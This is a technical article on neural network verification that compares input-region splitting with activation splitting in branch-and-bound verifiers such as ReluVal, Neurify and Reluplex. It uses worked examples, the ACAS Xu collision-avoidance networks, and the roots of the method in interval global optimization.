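# Splitting the Input Region to Verify Neural Networks, and When It Beats Splitting Activations

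## The verification problem and two ways of dividing it

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that its output stays within stated limits for every input in a given region. Testing cannot prove this, because it checks only finitely many of the region's infinitely many inputs. This shortcoming matters most when a network controls a machine. Engineers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters to help certify an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that if a neural network gives the advice, no finite number of simulations can rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

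A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, rarely succeeds in one step. It computes guaranteed limits on the network's output, but these are often too loose to complete the proof. When they are, the verifier divides the problem and computes new, tighter limits for each part. Input splitting cuts the region of inputs in two. Activation splitting creates one case where a chosen neuron is on and another where it is off.

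### The question and its margin

In a feed-forward network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. Much of the verification literature concerns ReLU, the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is on when the input to its ReLU is positive and off when it is negative.

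A verification question consists of a network, an input box that gives each input an interval (for example, a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet), and a property, which is a statement about the outputs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) puts every such question into one form by adding the property to the network as extra layers. The extended network outputs a single number, the margin, which is positive exactly when the property holds. If the property requires a weighted sum of outputs to exceed some constant b, the extra layer computes the sum and subtracts b. If two requirements must both hold, the margin is the smaller of their two margins; if at least one must hold, it is the larger. For an image classifier that must keep its label under small changes to the picture, the margin is the score of the correct label minus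 the highest score of any other label.

Verification now means determining whether the minimum margin over the box is positive. If it is, the property holds everywhere in the box. Otherwise, the input that attains the minimum is a counterexample.

Without activation functions, verification would be a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. With ReLUs, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

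### Bounds that are safe but loose

Verifiers therefore start by computing a lower bound on the minimum rather than its exact value. If the bound is positive, the property is proved. The bound must be sound, meaning that it never exceeds the true minimum. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) similarly calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. Rounding errors can make actual programs fall slightly short of this. Katz and colleagues limited these errors in their solver but conceded that they could not guarantee soundness.

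The simplest bounding method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the network's calculation with a range. If one value lies in [0, 1] and another in [2, 3], their sum lies in [2, 4]. ReLU is applied to both ends of a range, so [−4, 4] becomes [0, 4]. A neuron whose computed input range includes both negative and positive values, as [−4, 4] does, is called unstable, because the range doesn't determine whether the neuron is on or off. Interval arithmetic is sound and takes little computation, but it treats each range as if it could vary independently of the others, so it allows combinations of values that no input can produce.

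Linear relaxation keeps some of the connection between neurons by enclosing each unstable ReLU between straight lines. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line that joins the function's values at the two ends, and at least αz for any α between 0 and 1. Stable ReLUs are always on or always off, so they are already linear and don't need to be enclosed. Substituting these lines back through the layers turns the lower bound on the margin into a linear function of the inputs. We can find its minimum over a box without any search by setting each input to whichever end of its interval makes the function smaller.

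### Branch and bound

When the bound comes out negative, the verifier has learned little. Either a counterexample exists or the bound is loose. Branch and bound, a scheme from mathematical optimization, deals with the uncertainty by splitting:

1. Take a subproblem from the list (at the start, the whole input box) and compute a lower bound on its margin.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem, since it cannot contain a counterexample.
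3. Otherwise run the network on one or more actual inputs from the subproblem. If the margin is zero or negative at any of them, stop and report that input as a counterexample.
4. If none turns up, split the subproblem, put the parts on the list and go back to step 1. An empty list completes the proof.

Step 3 has to use real inputs because a relaxation can produce false counterexamples. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), the bounding step returns a candidate that satisfies the relaxed equations but may not satisfy the network's own, so the verifier must check the candidate before reporting it.

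The scheme doesn't specify which subproblem to take next, how to split it, or how to bound it. Bunel and colleagues showed that several verifiers that looked quite different, including the Reluplex solver of Katz and colleagues, are the same loop with different choices for these three steps. Researchers can therefore study the split separately, though in practice a split that works well with one bounding method may help little with another.

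A complete verifier, given enough time, returns a proof or a counterexample for every problem in its class. Activation splitting can achieve this for ReLU networks because a network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and the network is linear under each one, so a linear program can check each pattern exactly. Katz and colleagues used this argument to prove that Reluplex is complete. The aim is to finish after checking far fewer than 2ⁿ patterns. Ugare and colleagues work through an example with four ReLUs and therefore 16 patterns. Linear relaxation alone gives a lower bound of −7 on the margin, which is inconclusive, but the splitting loop completes the proof after four splits and nine bound computations.

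### One example, split both ways

Bunel and colleagues use a network small enough to check by hand. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range over [−2, 2]. There are two hidden neurons,

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂),

and the output is y = −a − b. The task is to prove that y > −5, so the margin is y + 5. At most one of the two neurons is on at any input, which means that y is simply −|x₁ + x₂|. Its true minimum is −4, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and the property holds with a margin of 1.

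Interval arithmetic does not capture this. It gives a range of [−4, 4] for both sums and [0, 4] for both neurons, so the bound on y is −8. Reaching −8 would require a = 4 and b = 4 at the same input, but a reaches 4 only at (2, 2) and b only at (−2, −2).

Splitting on the state of neuron a gives two cases. If a is on, then x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so b's input, which is the same sum with its sign reversed, cannot be positive. Therefore b = 0 and y ≥ −4. If a is off, then a = 0 and b is at most 4, so again y ≥ −4. This one split proves the property, but only if the verifier uses the constraint from a to tighten b's range. If it leaves b's range at [0, 4] when a is on, the bound for that case stays at −8. Bunel and colleagues add the constraint to a linear program, while *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adds it to linear relaxation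 with Lagrange multipliers, a standard device for building a constraint into a bound.

Input splitting needs nothing of the kind. Cut x₁ at zero and run the same interval calculation on each half. With x₁ in [0, 2], the sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [−2, 4], so a is at most 4, b is at most 2, and y ≥ −6. The other half gives −6 too, by symmetry. That is better than −8 but still short of −5. Cutting x₂ at zero in both halves leaves four boxes:

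| x₁ | x₂ | Range of x₁ + x₂ | Interval bound on y | True minimum of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 0] | [−2, 0] | [−4, 0] | −4 | −4 |
| [−2, 0] | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] | −4 | −2 |
| [0, 2] | [−2, 0] | [−2, 2] | −4 | −2 |
| [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | −4 | −4 |

All four bounds exceed −5, which completes the proof. Input splitting took seven bound computations, counting every box along the way, while activation splitting took three.

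Linear relaxation needs no split here. With l = −4 and u = 4, the upper lines are a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. Adding them cancels the inputs and leaves a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4. (Bunel and colleagues give −3 as the lower bound that Planet, an earlier solver, obtains here by linear relaxation. That must be an error, since y equals −4 at (2, 2).) Activation splitting therefore has an advantage in this example only under the weaker bounding method, and the number of splits means little unless one also knows how the verifier computed its bounds.

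The output is linear on each side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 and bends along it. Fixing the state of neuron a cuts the square along this line, so the network is linear in each part. A cut at a fixed value of x₁ or x₂ cannot follow a diagonal, so the line still crosses the two off-diagonal boxes in the table. Both neurons are still unstable in those boxes, and the bound of −4 is twice as far from zero as the true minimum of −2. Halving both sides of the boxes again would bring the bound to −2 and the true minimum to −1 in the smaller boxes that the line crosses. The gap shrinks with the box but never reaches zero. This is harmless here because y is far from −5 near the line. In a network whose margin is smallest at such a bend, the verifier may have to use much smaller boxes.

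The advantage of an input cut is that it can narrow the ranges of many neurons at once. The cut of x₁ narrowed the ranges of both neurons, and in a deeper network it can narrow ranges in every layer. Bunel and colleagues make this one of their two arguments for input splitting. They note that the verifier can easily recompute tighter bounds for all layers, whereas fixing a neuron deep in the network may not tighten the bounds for earlier layers. Their other argument is that input splitting is simpler, because half of a box is always another box with real inputs in it, while a set of fixed neuron states can contradict itself. In the example, the only inputs that fit "both neurons on" are those on the crease, where both sums are zero. However, a network usually has far more unstable neurons than inputs, so activation splitting gives the verifier more places to cut. The number of boxes can also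 grow steeply with the number of inputs.

Both splits are in current use. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes splitting on neurons as the common choice, but Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, built their verifier ReluVal on input splitting. Some tools do both. According to the developers' descriptions reproduced by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and ReLUs on larger ones, and CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

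### Which activation functions each split suits

The activation split above is exact because ReLU's graph consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. Knowing which side of zero the neuron's input falls on therefore determines which linear function ReLU applies. The same holds for other activations made of straight pieces, with one case per piece.

A smooth activation such as tanh, an S-shaped curve, has no straight pieces. Restricting a tanh neuron's input to positive values leaves a curve that still needs a relaxation, only over a shorter range. No finite number of splits makes the neuron linear, so the argument for completeness by counting patterns fails. There is also no longer a special reason to cut at zero. Shi and colleagues optimize the cutting point instead. For each possible range of a neuron's input, they look for the point that minimizes the total area between the upper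 and lower lines of the relaxation on the two sides. They store the answers in a table before verification begins and look them up during the search.

Splitting smooth neurons works, and the gain is sometimes large. On a network with sine activations, which are strongly curved, it raised the share of questions that the verifier answered with a proof from 4% to 60%. But splitting a smooth neuron differs from fixing a ReLU. It narrows an interval inside the network, much as input splitting narrows one at its input.

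Input splitting works unchanged for activation functions other than ReLU. It requires only a method that bounds the activation function over an interval and gives tighter bounds as the interval narrows. Interval arithmetic does this as easily for tanh as for ReLU. Because tanh is always increasing, its range over an interval runs from its value at the lower end to its value at the upper end.

### ACAS Xu

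Researchers have long tested both kinds of split on ACAS Xu, a set of small neural networks named after a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises an aircraft (the "ownship") how to turn when another aircraft (the "intruder") comes near. Its designers originally stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. The networks were trained to reproduce the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

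Katz and colleagues introduced these networks to verification and describe them in detail. The system works from seven quantities. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, take only a few fixed values in this design: five for the advisory and nine for the time. Each combination has its own network, which makes 45. The other five quantities are the inputs of every network:

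- the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, 300 in all, and about 13,000 parameters. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The advisory with the lowest score is the one to follow, which is easy to get backwards when reading the properties.

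Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, whose input boxes have very different sizes. Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and closing. Its box covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and angles within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and the network must not rate "clear of conflict" as the best advisory. The margin for this property is the largest of four differences, each being the score for "clear of conflict" minus the score for one other advisory. Property 7 requires that the network for the largest vertical separation never advise a strong turn, and its box covers every angle, every heading and all distances up to 60,760 feet. Property 6 leaves out a band of angles around straight ahead, so its region is two separate boxes.

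Reluplex, which splits only on neurons, needed far more splits for some of these questions than for others. For property 4, another case with a small box, it needed 23,940 splits in total to finish the proofs on 42 networks. Property 1 leaves both angles free and caps the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex needed more than 1.5 million splits to prove it on 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on property 7, which Katz and colleagues attribute to the large input region and the particular network. Each split tightened the ranges of other neurons, so after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the solver could often settle the state of all the rest without further splits.

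The networks are tiny by current standards, but Ladner and colleagues still list ACAS Xu in the regular track of the 2026 competition, with 186 separate questions. The same competition includes image classifiers with thousands of inputs and millions of parameters. ACAS Xu has five inputs and 300 neurons, which puts it among the networks where cutting the input box is most practical.

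## How a verifier proves a property by halving boxes

ReluVal, the input-splitting verifier that Wang and colleagues built in 2018, bounds the network's output with a refined form of interval arithmetic, without linear programming or a logic solver. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, ReluVal halves the input box and repeats the calculation on each half. The method fits in a few lines of pseudocode, and researchers were still extending ReluVal's code in 2026.

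### A steering network with two inputs

Wang and colleagues explain the method on a toy network that steers an aircraft. The input x is the distance to an intruder, which ranges over [4, 6], and y is the intruder's angle of approach, which ranges over [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y. The output is the first value minus the second, a steering angle that must not exceed 20. Both hidden values are positive throughout the box, so both neurons are always on and the network computes x + 2y. Its true range is [6, 16], which is within the limit.

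Plain interval arithmetic nevertheless fails to prove the property. It gives the hidden neurons the ranges [11, 27] and [5, 11], so it bounds the output between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22. The output cannot reach 22, because 2x + 3y equals 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, while x + y equals 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1. The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic lets a variable take a different value each time it appears. This is called the dependency problem, and it also caused the looseness in the earlier example with neurons a and b.

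Halving a box leaves each variable less room to take different values. Here is the steering network before and after a cut of y at 3:

| Box (x in [4, 6]) | 2x + 3y | x + y | Interval bound on output | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y in [1, 5] | [11, 27] | [5, 11] | [0, 22] | [6, 16] |
| y in [1, 3] | [11, 21] | [5, 9] | [2, 16] | [6, 12] |
| y in [3, 5] | [17, 27] | [7, 11] | [6, 20] | [10, 16] |

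The two halves together give [2, 20], which is just enough for the proof. The excess width (the computed width minus the true width) falls from 12 for the whole box to 8 for each half. Cutting x at 5 instead would have left an upper bound of 21 and required more cuts. ReluVal chooses which input to cut by using the network's gradients to estimate how strongly each one affects the output, and here it would choose y.

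### Carrying equations instead of ranges

A better bounding method can verify the steering network without any cuts. For each neuron, ReluVal stores two linear equations in the network's inputs: a lower one that never exceeds the neuron's value and an upper one that never falls below it. In the first layer, both are simply the neuron's weighted sum. ReluVal subtracts x + y from 2x + 3y as equations to get x + 2y, and only then substitutes the input ranges, which gives the exact output range, [6, 16].

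In later layers, ReluVal builds a neuron's upper equation by multiplying positive weights by the previous layer's upper equations and negative weights by its lower ones. It does the reverse for the lower equation. The equations stay exact as long as the calculation consists only of weighted sums.

The ReLUs are the difficulty. ReluVal computes the smallest and largest values of both equations over the box and then treats each neuron in one of three ways:

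- If the upper equation is never positive, the neuron is off, and both equations become 0.
- If the lower equation is never negative, the neuron is on, and both equations pass through unchanged.
- If neither holds, ReluVal treats the neuron as unstable. The lower equation becomes 0, and the upper equation becomes a constant, its own largest value. (An upper equation that is positive throughout the box can stay as it is.)

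The last case brings the dependency problem back, because a constant drops the neuron's dependence on the inputs. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give a small example. Their network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) for x and y in [0, 1], which equals the larger of x and y and so never exceeds 1. The second neuron is unstable, since y − x ranges over [−1, 1]. ReluVal's rule therefore replaces its lower and upper equations with 0 and 1. This bounds the output between x and x + 1, which gives the range [0, 2], the same as plain interval arithmetic.

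Cutting the box therefore narrows the ranges, as in the table, and also makes some neurons stable, which lets ReluVal keep more equations through to the output. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the equations cut the average depth of the search by up to 49% compared with plain intervals, and the running time by 99.99%. A shallower search can save this much time because the number of boxes can double with every level. A full search 26 levels deep ends in 67 million boxes, while one 13 levels deep ends in 8,192.

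### The search

The complete procedure is the branch-and-bound loop with ReluVal's choices filled in:

```
prove(box, depth):
    compute the output range over the box from the equations
    if the whole range satisfies the property: return "safe"
    run the network at the midpoint of the box
    if the property fails there: return the midpoint as a counterexample
    if depth has reached the limit: return "undecided"
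    choose the input with the most influence on the output
    cut the box at the midpoint of that input's interval
    return the results of prove(left half, depth + 1)
                      and prove(right half, depth + 1)
```

The calls form a binary tree with the original box at the top. Each cut adds two branches, and a branch ends when its box is safe, contains a counterexample or reaches the limit. The property holds if every branch ends in a safe box. ReluVal also tests whether the output only rises or only falls as one input increases. If so, it needs to check only the two ends of that input's interval instead of cutting it.

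Testing one midpoint per box can find counterexamples because ReluVal halves only the boxes where the bound has failed, so the midpoints become denser in the doubtful parts of the region. Wang and colleagues tried ReluVal on 40 ACAS Xu questions whose properties are false, and it found a counterexample for every one. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which follows gradients from random starting points, succeeded on 24 questions with 50 starting points and on 6 with 10. ReluVal's perfect score is no surprise if the 40 questions were identified using ReluVal, which seems likely, but the attack's failures still show how easily a test that finds nothing can mislead. ReluVal's search can be slow because it doesn't try to move from a midpoint towards a violation, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, a thesis on the later verifier VeriNet, points out.

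### Sharing the boxes among processors

Once ReluVal has cut a box, it can check the halves independently, so it can check them on different processor cores with very little communication between them. Wang and colleagues consider this a major advantage over solver-based tools such as Reluplex, which are hard to run in parallel.

The tree rarely grows evenly, though. The bound may be tight enough after two cuts in one part of the region but need twenty near a decision boundary. If each core receives an equal share of the original box, most cores soon finish and wait for a few slow ones, as Wang and colleagues observed. Starting a new thread for every box would avoid the waiting but add a lot of overhead, and nobody can predict how deep a branch will go. ReluVal instead identifies the parts of the tree that are growing deep during the run and redistributes their boxes to idle cores.

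### Why the bounds need outward rounding

Rounding errors can make a verifier unsound by pushing a bound inward. Suppose a neuron's true range is [0.00000001, 0.00000002] and the machine keeps seven decimals. It stores [0, 0]. A weight of 1,000 in the next layer should produce [0.00001, 0.00002], but the machine again computes [0, 0], an interval that contains none of the possible values. (Real floating-point numbers keep more digits near zero than this example allows, but they lose digits in a similar way when a program adds a small number to a large one.)

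To guard against rounding errors, the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which widens the intervals slightly but keeps them valid. Wang and colleagues found that some counterexamples reported by Reluplex came from rounding, so they removed two networks from one comparison.

Rounding every calculation outward is difficult. The VeriNet thesis considers a network with 784 inputs and two layers of 512 neurons, where one matrix product takes about 200 million multiplications. Allowing for an error of 10⁻⁸ in each would widen the bounds by about 2, enough to make many proofs fail. Fast matrix libraries also don't usually support outward rounding. According to the thesis, ReluVal's successor Neurify rounds outward when it turns equations into numbers but not inside the matrix products, so its bounds are not strictly guaranteed. ReluVal uses the same matrix library,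 OpenBLAS, so its bounds may have the same problem, although Wang and colleagues describe rounding every newly calculated interval outward. Rounding errors on the ACAS Xu networks should be much smaller because their layers have only 50 neurons.

### A map of safe and unsafe inputs

By default, ReluVal stops once it has an answer for the whole box. Users can tell it to continue after a counterexample, and the tree then shows where the property holds.

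Wang and colleagues used ReluVal to check whether an ACAS Xu network advises a strong right turn, as it should, when the intruder's distance varies from 400 to 10,000 feet and the other four inputs stay fixed. They divided the distance into 262,144 (2¹⁸) pieces, each covering less than half an inch. ReluVal proved 163,915 pieces safe and found a counterexample in 98,229. It also listed one piece as undecided, although the other two counts already add up to 262,144. The safe pieces cover all distances from 400 to about 6,402 feet, and the violations lie beyond that. For another property, the violations fell into two bands with a safe stretch between them.

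An engineer can do more with such a map than with a counterexample alone. For example, the network could give advice only at distances where ReluVal has proved it correct, and another system could cover the rest. A piece labeled safe contains no violations, but one labeled unsafe contains at least one and may otherwise be harmless. The number of pieces is manageable only because a single input varies. Dividing all five inputs as finely would produce 2⁹⁰ boxes.

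### What Neurify changed

The same year, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced Neurify, which changed both the bounding method and the split.

Neurify's bounding method keeps an equation for each unstable neuron where ReluVal would substitute constants. If the neuron's input z ranges over [l, u], Neurify bounds the ReLU above by the usual line from linear relaxation and below by the parallel line uz/(u − l). The largest distance between either line and the true ReLU is −ul/(u − l). For an input range of [−1, 1], this distance is 1/2, compared with 1 for ReluVal's constants. When unstable neurons in earlier layers have already made the lower and upper equations differ, Neurify relaxes each equation over its own range. On the network that computes the larger of x and y, the output now lies between (x + y)/2 and (x + y + 1)/2, so the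 upper bound falls from 2 to 3/2.

Relaxed equations usually give tighter bounds than constants, but not always. The VeriNet thesis describes a network with one input and three hidden neurons for which plain intervals give the exact range [0, 1] and the relaxed equations give [−1/4, 5/4]. The relaxed bounds can be looser because the calculation can use a neuron's upper line in one place and its lower line in another, which is another instance of the dependency problem. Later versions of ReluVal and Neurify therefore carry one equation per neuron and a separate error term for each unstable neuron before it. Errors from the same neuron can then partly cancel, which tightens the bound on this network to [−1/6, 1].

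Neurify splits on neurons instead of inputs because bisecting inputs becomes much less efficient as their number grows. Wang and colleagues observe that all the looseness in the equations comes from unstable neurons, which they call overestimated nodes. Neurify ranks these neurons by how strongly the output responds to them and splits on the most influential one. It sends each case to a linear-programming solver with the condition that the neuron is on or off. If the solver finds that no input can satisfy the relaxed equations and violate the property, that case is proved. Otherwise the solver returns a candidate counterexample, which Neurify checks on the real network. These candidates make Neurify's search for violations more directed than ReluVal's, which checks midpoints.

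A one-page summary of *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* contains a worked example. Two hidden neurons receive 2x − 3y and x + 4y, with x and y in [0, 1], and the output is the sum of their values after ReLU. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 5.5. Only the first neuron is unstable. ReluVal's constants give an upper bound of 7 and Neurify's relaxation gives 5.8, so neither proves the property. Splitting on the first neuron proves it, because the output is 3x + y when the neuron is on, which is at most 4, and x + 4y when it is off, which is at most 5. Cutting the box once at y = 1/2 would also have worked with Neurify's relaxation, which gives upper bounds of about 4.1 and 5.3 for the two halves.

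Halving may never finish, as Hjort and Rezine show with their two-input network. To prove that the larger of x and y is at most 1, the verifier must check the box that touches the corner (1, 1). If its sides have length s, Neurify's relaxation gives an upper bound of 1 + s/2, which exceeds 1 however small the box becomes. Splitting on the unstable neuron finishes at once, because the output is y when the neuron is on and x when it is off. The example depends on the limit being exactly equal to the largest possible output. Had the limit been 1.01, halving would have succeeded once the sides were shorter than 0.02. ReluVal's test for rising and falling outputs might also let halving finish, since this output never falls as x or y increases.

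Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, cuts the input region along the line where a neuron switches on, which in this case is the diagonal x = y. On ACAS Xu it needed up to 100 times fewer splits than ReluVal. DCut builds on ReluVal's code but uses Neurify's relaxation, so some of that reduction may come from the relaxation and not from the slanted cuts. DCut also has to solve small linear programs for every cut, so fewer splits do not guarantee a shorter running time.

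### Does Neurify cut inputs on ACAS Xu?

Splitting on neurons was one of Neurify's main contributions, although it often appears in lists of input-splitting tools. Wang and colleagues describe splitting inputs only for changes in an image's brightness or contrast. All the pixels change together in these cases, so a single split can halve every input's interval.

The VeriNet thesis, however, reports that the version of Neurify used in the ACAS Xu experiments still split the input region and was very similar to ReluVal. The Neurify paper's supplement plots search depth for 37 ACAS Xu cases and describes the search as splitting on neurons. But Wang and colleagues attribute Neurify's speed on these networks, on average 20 times that of ReluVal, to the relaxation and don't mention the new split, which fits the thesis's account. It is therefore safest to treat the ACAS Xu version of Neurify as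 an input splitter with better bounds, and its speed there as poor evidence for activation splitting.

### Many boxes at once on a graphics processor

ReluVal gives each processor core its own boxes. A graphics processor (GPU) can process more boxes at once, because it performs the same arithmetic on thousands of rows of numbers in parallel. The boxes can share this arithmetic because they all pass through the same network, with the same weights.

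A verifier that uses plain intervals can describe each box by its centre c and its half-widths r. A layer with weights W and constants b moves the centre to Wc + b and changes the half-widths to |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. If the verifier stacks the centres of 10,000 boxes in one table and their half-widths in another, two matrix multiplications take them all through the layer. ReLU applies to each entry separately. At the output, the verifier discards the boxes that satisfy the property, halves the others and fills the free rows with waiting boxes. Because all the waiting boxes share one pool, deep branches no longer delay particular cores. The GPU is underused only when few boxes remain or at the start, since turning one box into 1,024 takes ten rounds of halving.

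Equations take more memory than intervals because each one needs a coefficient for every input. In an ACAS Xu network, which has 5 inputs, the equations for a layer of 50 neurons have 250 coefficients per box. In a network with 784 inputs, the equations for a layer of 512 neurons have about 400,000 per box, so the verifier can fit far fewer boxes in memory at once.

The GPU can also help decide where to cut by evaluating possible splits in parallel. *A Unifying PREiMage APproximation Framework for Neural Networks* does this for splits on both inputs and neurons, and adopts the GPU-based bounding of leading robustness verifiers. It computes inner and outer approximations of the set of inputs that lead to a chosen set of outputs. The user can stop the refinement at any time and keep the approximation obtained so far.

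## Interval branch and bound in global optimization

ReluVal's basic loop comes from global optimization, the search for the lowest value of a function over a region, and is decades older than neural network verification. Finding the smallest margin over an input box is one such problem, so results from global optimization on how many boxes a search needs also apply to verifiers. However, most of the test functions in global optimization were smooth formulas with few variables, and some of the field's tools depend on that smoothness.

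### From Moore's intervals to a search

Ramon Moore conceived interval analysis in 1958, according to the obituary *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)*. The software archive Netlib lists his 1962 Stanford thesis as *Interval Arithmetic and Automatic Error Analysis in Digital Computing*. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors and also bounds a function over a whole box. Replacing every variable in a formula with its interval gives the natural interval extension.

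These bounds are often too wide. One remedy is to divide each side of the box into N equal pieces and bound the function on every small box, but with n variables that makes Nⁿ boxes. Skelboe (1974), in *Computation of rational interval functions*, subdivided the intervals and recomputed the expression on the parts. *On Computing the Range of Values* credits him with the idea that saves most of the work. If the function does better at a single point in one half of a box than it can anywhere in the other half, the search can ignore that other half.

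The resulting method is the Moore-Skelboe algorithm. Van Emden and Moa, in *Termination criteria in the Moore-Skelboe Algorithm for Global Optimization by Interval Arithmetic*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. Keep a list of boxes that together cover the region, in order of their lower bounds.
2. Take the box with the lowest lower bound, cut it in two, bound the halves and put them back in order.
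3. Stop when the computed range over the first box is narrower than a chosen tolerance. This range contains the global minimum.

Ichida and Fujii later added a step that discards any box whose lower bound exceeds a value the function is known to reach, such as its value at the midpoint of any box.

For example, f(x) = x² − x on [0, 4] has its minimum of −1/4 at x = 1/2. The first cut gives computed ranges of [−2, 4] on [0, 2] and [0, 14] on [2, 4]. The search cuts [0, 2] next because its lower bound is lower. The function equals −1/4 at 1/2, the midpoint of the new box [0, 1]. The lower bound on [2, 4] is 0, which is greater than −1/4, so the search discards that box.

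Csendes and Ratz (1997), in *Subdivision Direction Selection in Interval Methods for Global Optimization*, note that discarding boxes this way saves memory but doesn't affect convergence. A box whose lower bound exceeds the minimum would never reach the front of the list anyway.

A verifier has an easier task than an optimizer because it needs only the sign of the minimum. It can discard any box whose lower bound is positive, even the one that contains the minimum. The order in which it processes boxes also matters less, because if the property holds, it must split every box whose lower bound is not positive. Taking the box with the lowest bound first can help only when the property fails, by finding a counterexample sooner.

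### How quickly the excess width shrinks

Du and Kearfott, in *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*, say that a bounding method has order α if the excess width (computed width minus true width) is at most K·wᵅ on every sufficiently small box. Here w is the box's longest side, and K is the same for every box. Halving the sides halves this limit at order 1 and quarters it at order 2.

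The natural interval extension generally has order 1. For x² − x on a box of width w to the right of 1/2, its excess width is exactly 2w. This excess comes from the dependency problem, since x appears twice.

Centred forms raise the order to 2 for smooth functions. The best known is the mean value form,

F(X) = f(c) + F′(X)(X − c),

where c is the midpoint of the box X and F′(X) is an interval that contains every slope of f in the box. In the example the slope is 2x − 1. On [2, 4] the value at the midpoint is 6, the slopes lie in [3, 7] and X − c is [−1, 1], so the form gives 6 ± 7, or [−1, 13]. Two successive halvings separate the methods:

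| Box | True range | Natural extension | Excess width | Mean value form | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 4] | [2, 12] | [0, 14] | 4 | [−1, 13] | 4 |
| [2, 3] | [2, 6] | [1, 7] | 2 | [1.25, 6.25] | 1 |
| [2, 2.5] | [2, 3.75] | [1.5, 4.25] | 1 | [1.8125, 3.8125] | 0.25 |

The excess width of the mean value form is w² here, because the form multiplies the spread of the slopes by the distance from the midpoint, and both shrink with the box. On wide boxes the form is looser than the natural extension, with an excess width of 16 on [2, 6] compared with 8. *On the Evaluation of Rational Functions in Interval Arithmetic* (Alefeld and Rokne, 1981) gives other expressions whose error shrinks with the square of the width.

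Second-order convergence is lost when a box contains a kink. The function |x|, which is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has slopes of −1 and 1 in every box around zero. On [−h, h] the mean value form gives [−h, h] while the true range is [0, h], so the excess width is always half the width of the box. Linear relaxation has the same limitation, since the gap between its lines and an unstable ReLU shrinks only in proportion to the neuron's input range. On boxes where every neuron is stable, the network is linear and the relaxation is exact, so all the excess width comes from boxes that a kink crosses.

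### Tools beyond bisection

Optimizers added several ways to shrink or discard a box without splitting it further. The simplest is the monotonicity test. A smooth function can have a minimum in the interior of a region only where all its slopes are zero, so Csendes and Ratz discard a box if the computed slope range for any variable excludes zero. On [2, 4] the slopes of x² − x lie in [3, 7], so the test would discard this box.

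A verifier can apply the test to ReLU networks by letting the slope of an unstable ReLU be anything from 0 to 1, which keeps the slope range valid at kinks. But the smallest margin often lies on the boundary of the input box, where slopes need not be zero, so discarding the box could lose that minimum. ReluVal therefore keeps the box and fixes the input at the ends of its interval.

Interval Newton steps narrow the search to where the slope is zero. In one variable, the step computes c − f′(c)/F″(X), where c is the midpoint of the box X and F″(X) is an interval containing all second derivatives in the box. It then keeps only the part of the box that overlaps the result. On [0, 2], the example has slope 1 at the midpoint and second derivative 2 everywhere, so one step gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, the exact minimizer. Most functions need several steps. If the box stops shrinking, the search can bisect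 it, as Kearfott describes in *Interval Newton/generalized bisection*. Adding bisection is useful because Newton steps alone may work poorly when there are several solutions, a difficulty Kearfott had noted in *Some Tests of Generalized Bisection* (1987).

These steps fail on ReLU networks. The second derivative is zero wherever the network is linear, so the formula divides by zero. At a kink the slope jumps, so no finite interval can contain its rate of change. *On Branching Rules in Second-Order Branch-and-Bound Methods for Global Optimization* (Ratz, 1996) uses a concavity test to discard boxes, and this test also relies on second derivatives. Both the steps and the test can still be used with smooth activations such as tanh.

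Constraint propagation needs no derivatives. Suppose a search for the minimum of x² − x on [0, 4] has found the value 0 at x = 1. Only points where x² ≤ x can match or improve on that value. Since x is at most 4, x² is at most 4, so x is at most 2. This removes half the box without splitting it. Repeating the argument lowers the limit to about 1.41, then 1.19, and eventually towards 1. Van Emden and Moa consider methods of this kind more effective than plain interval arithmetic.

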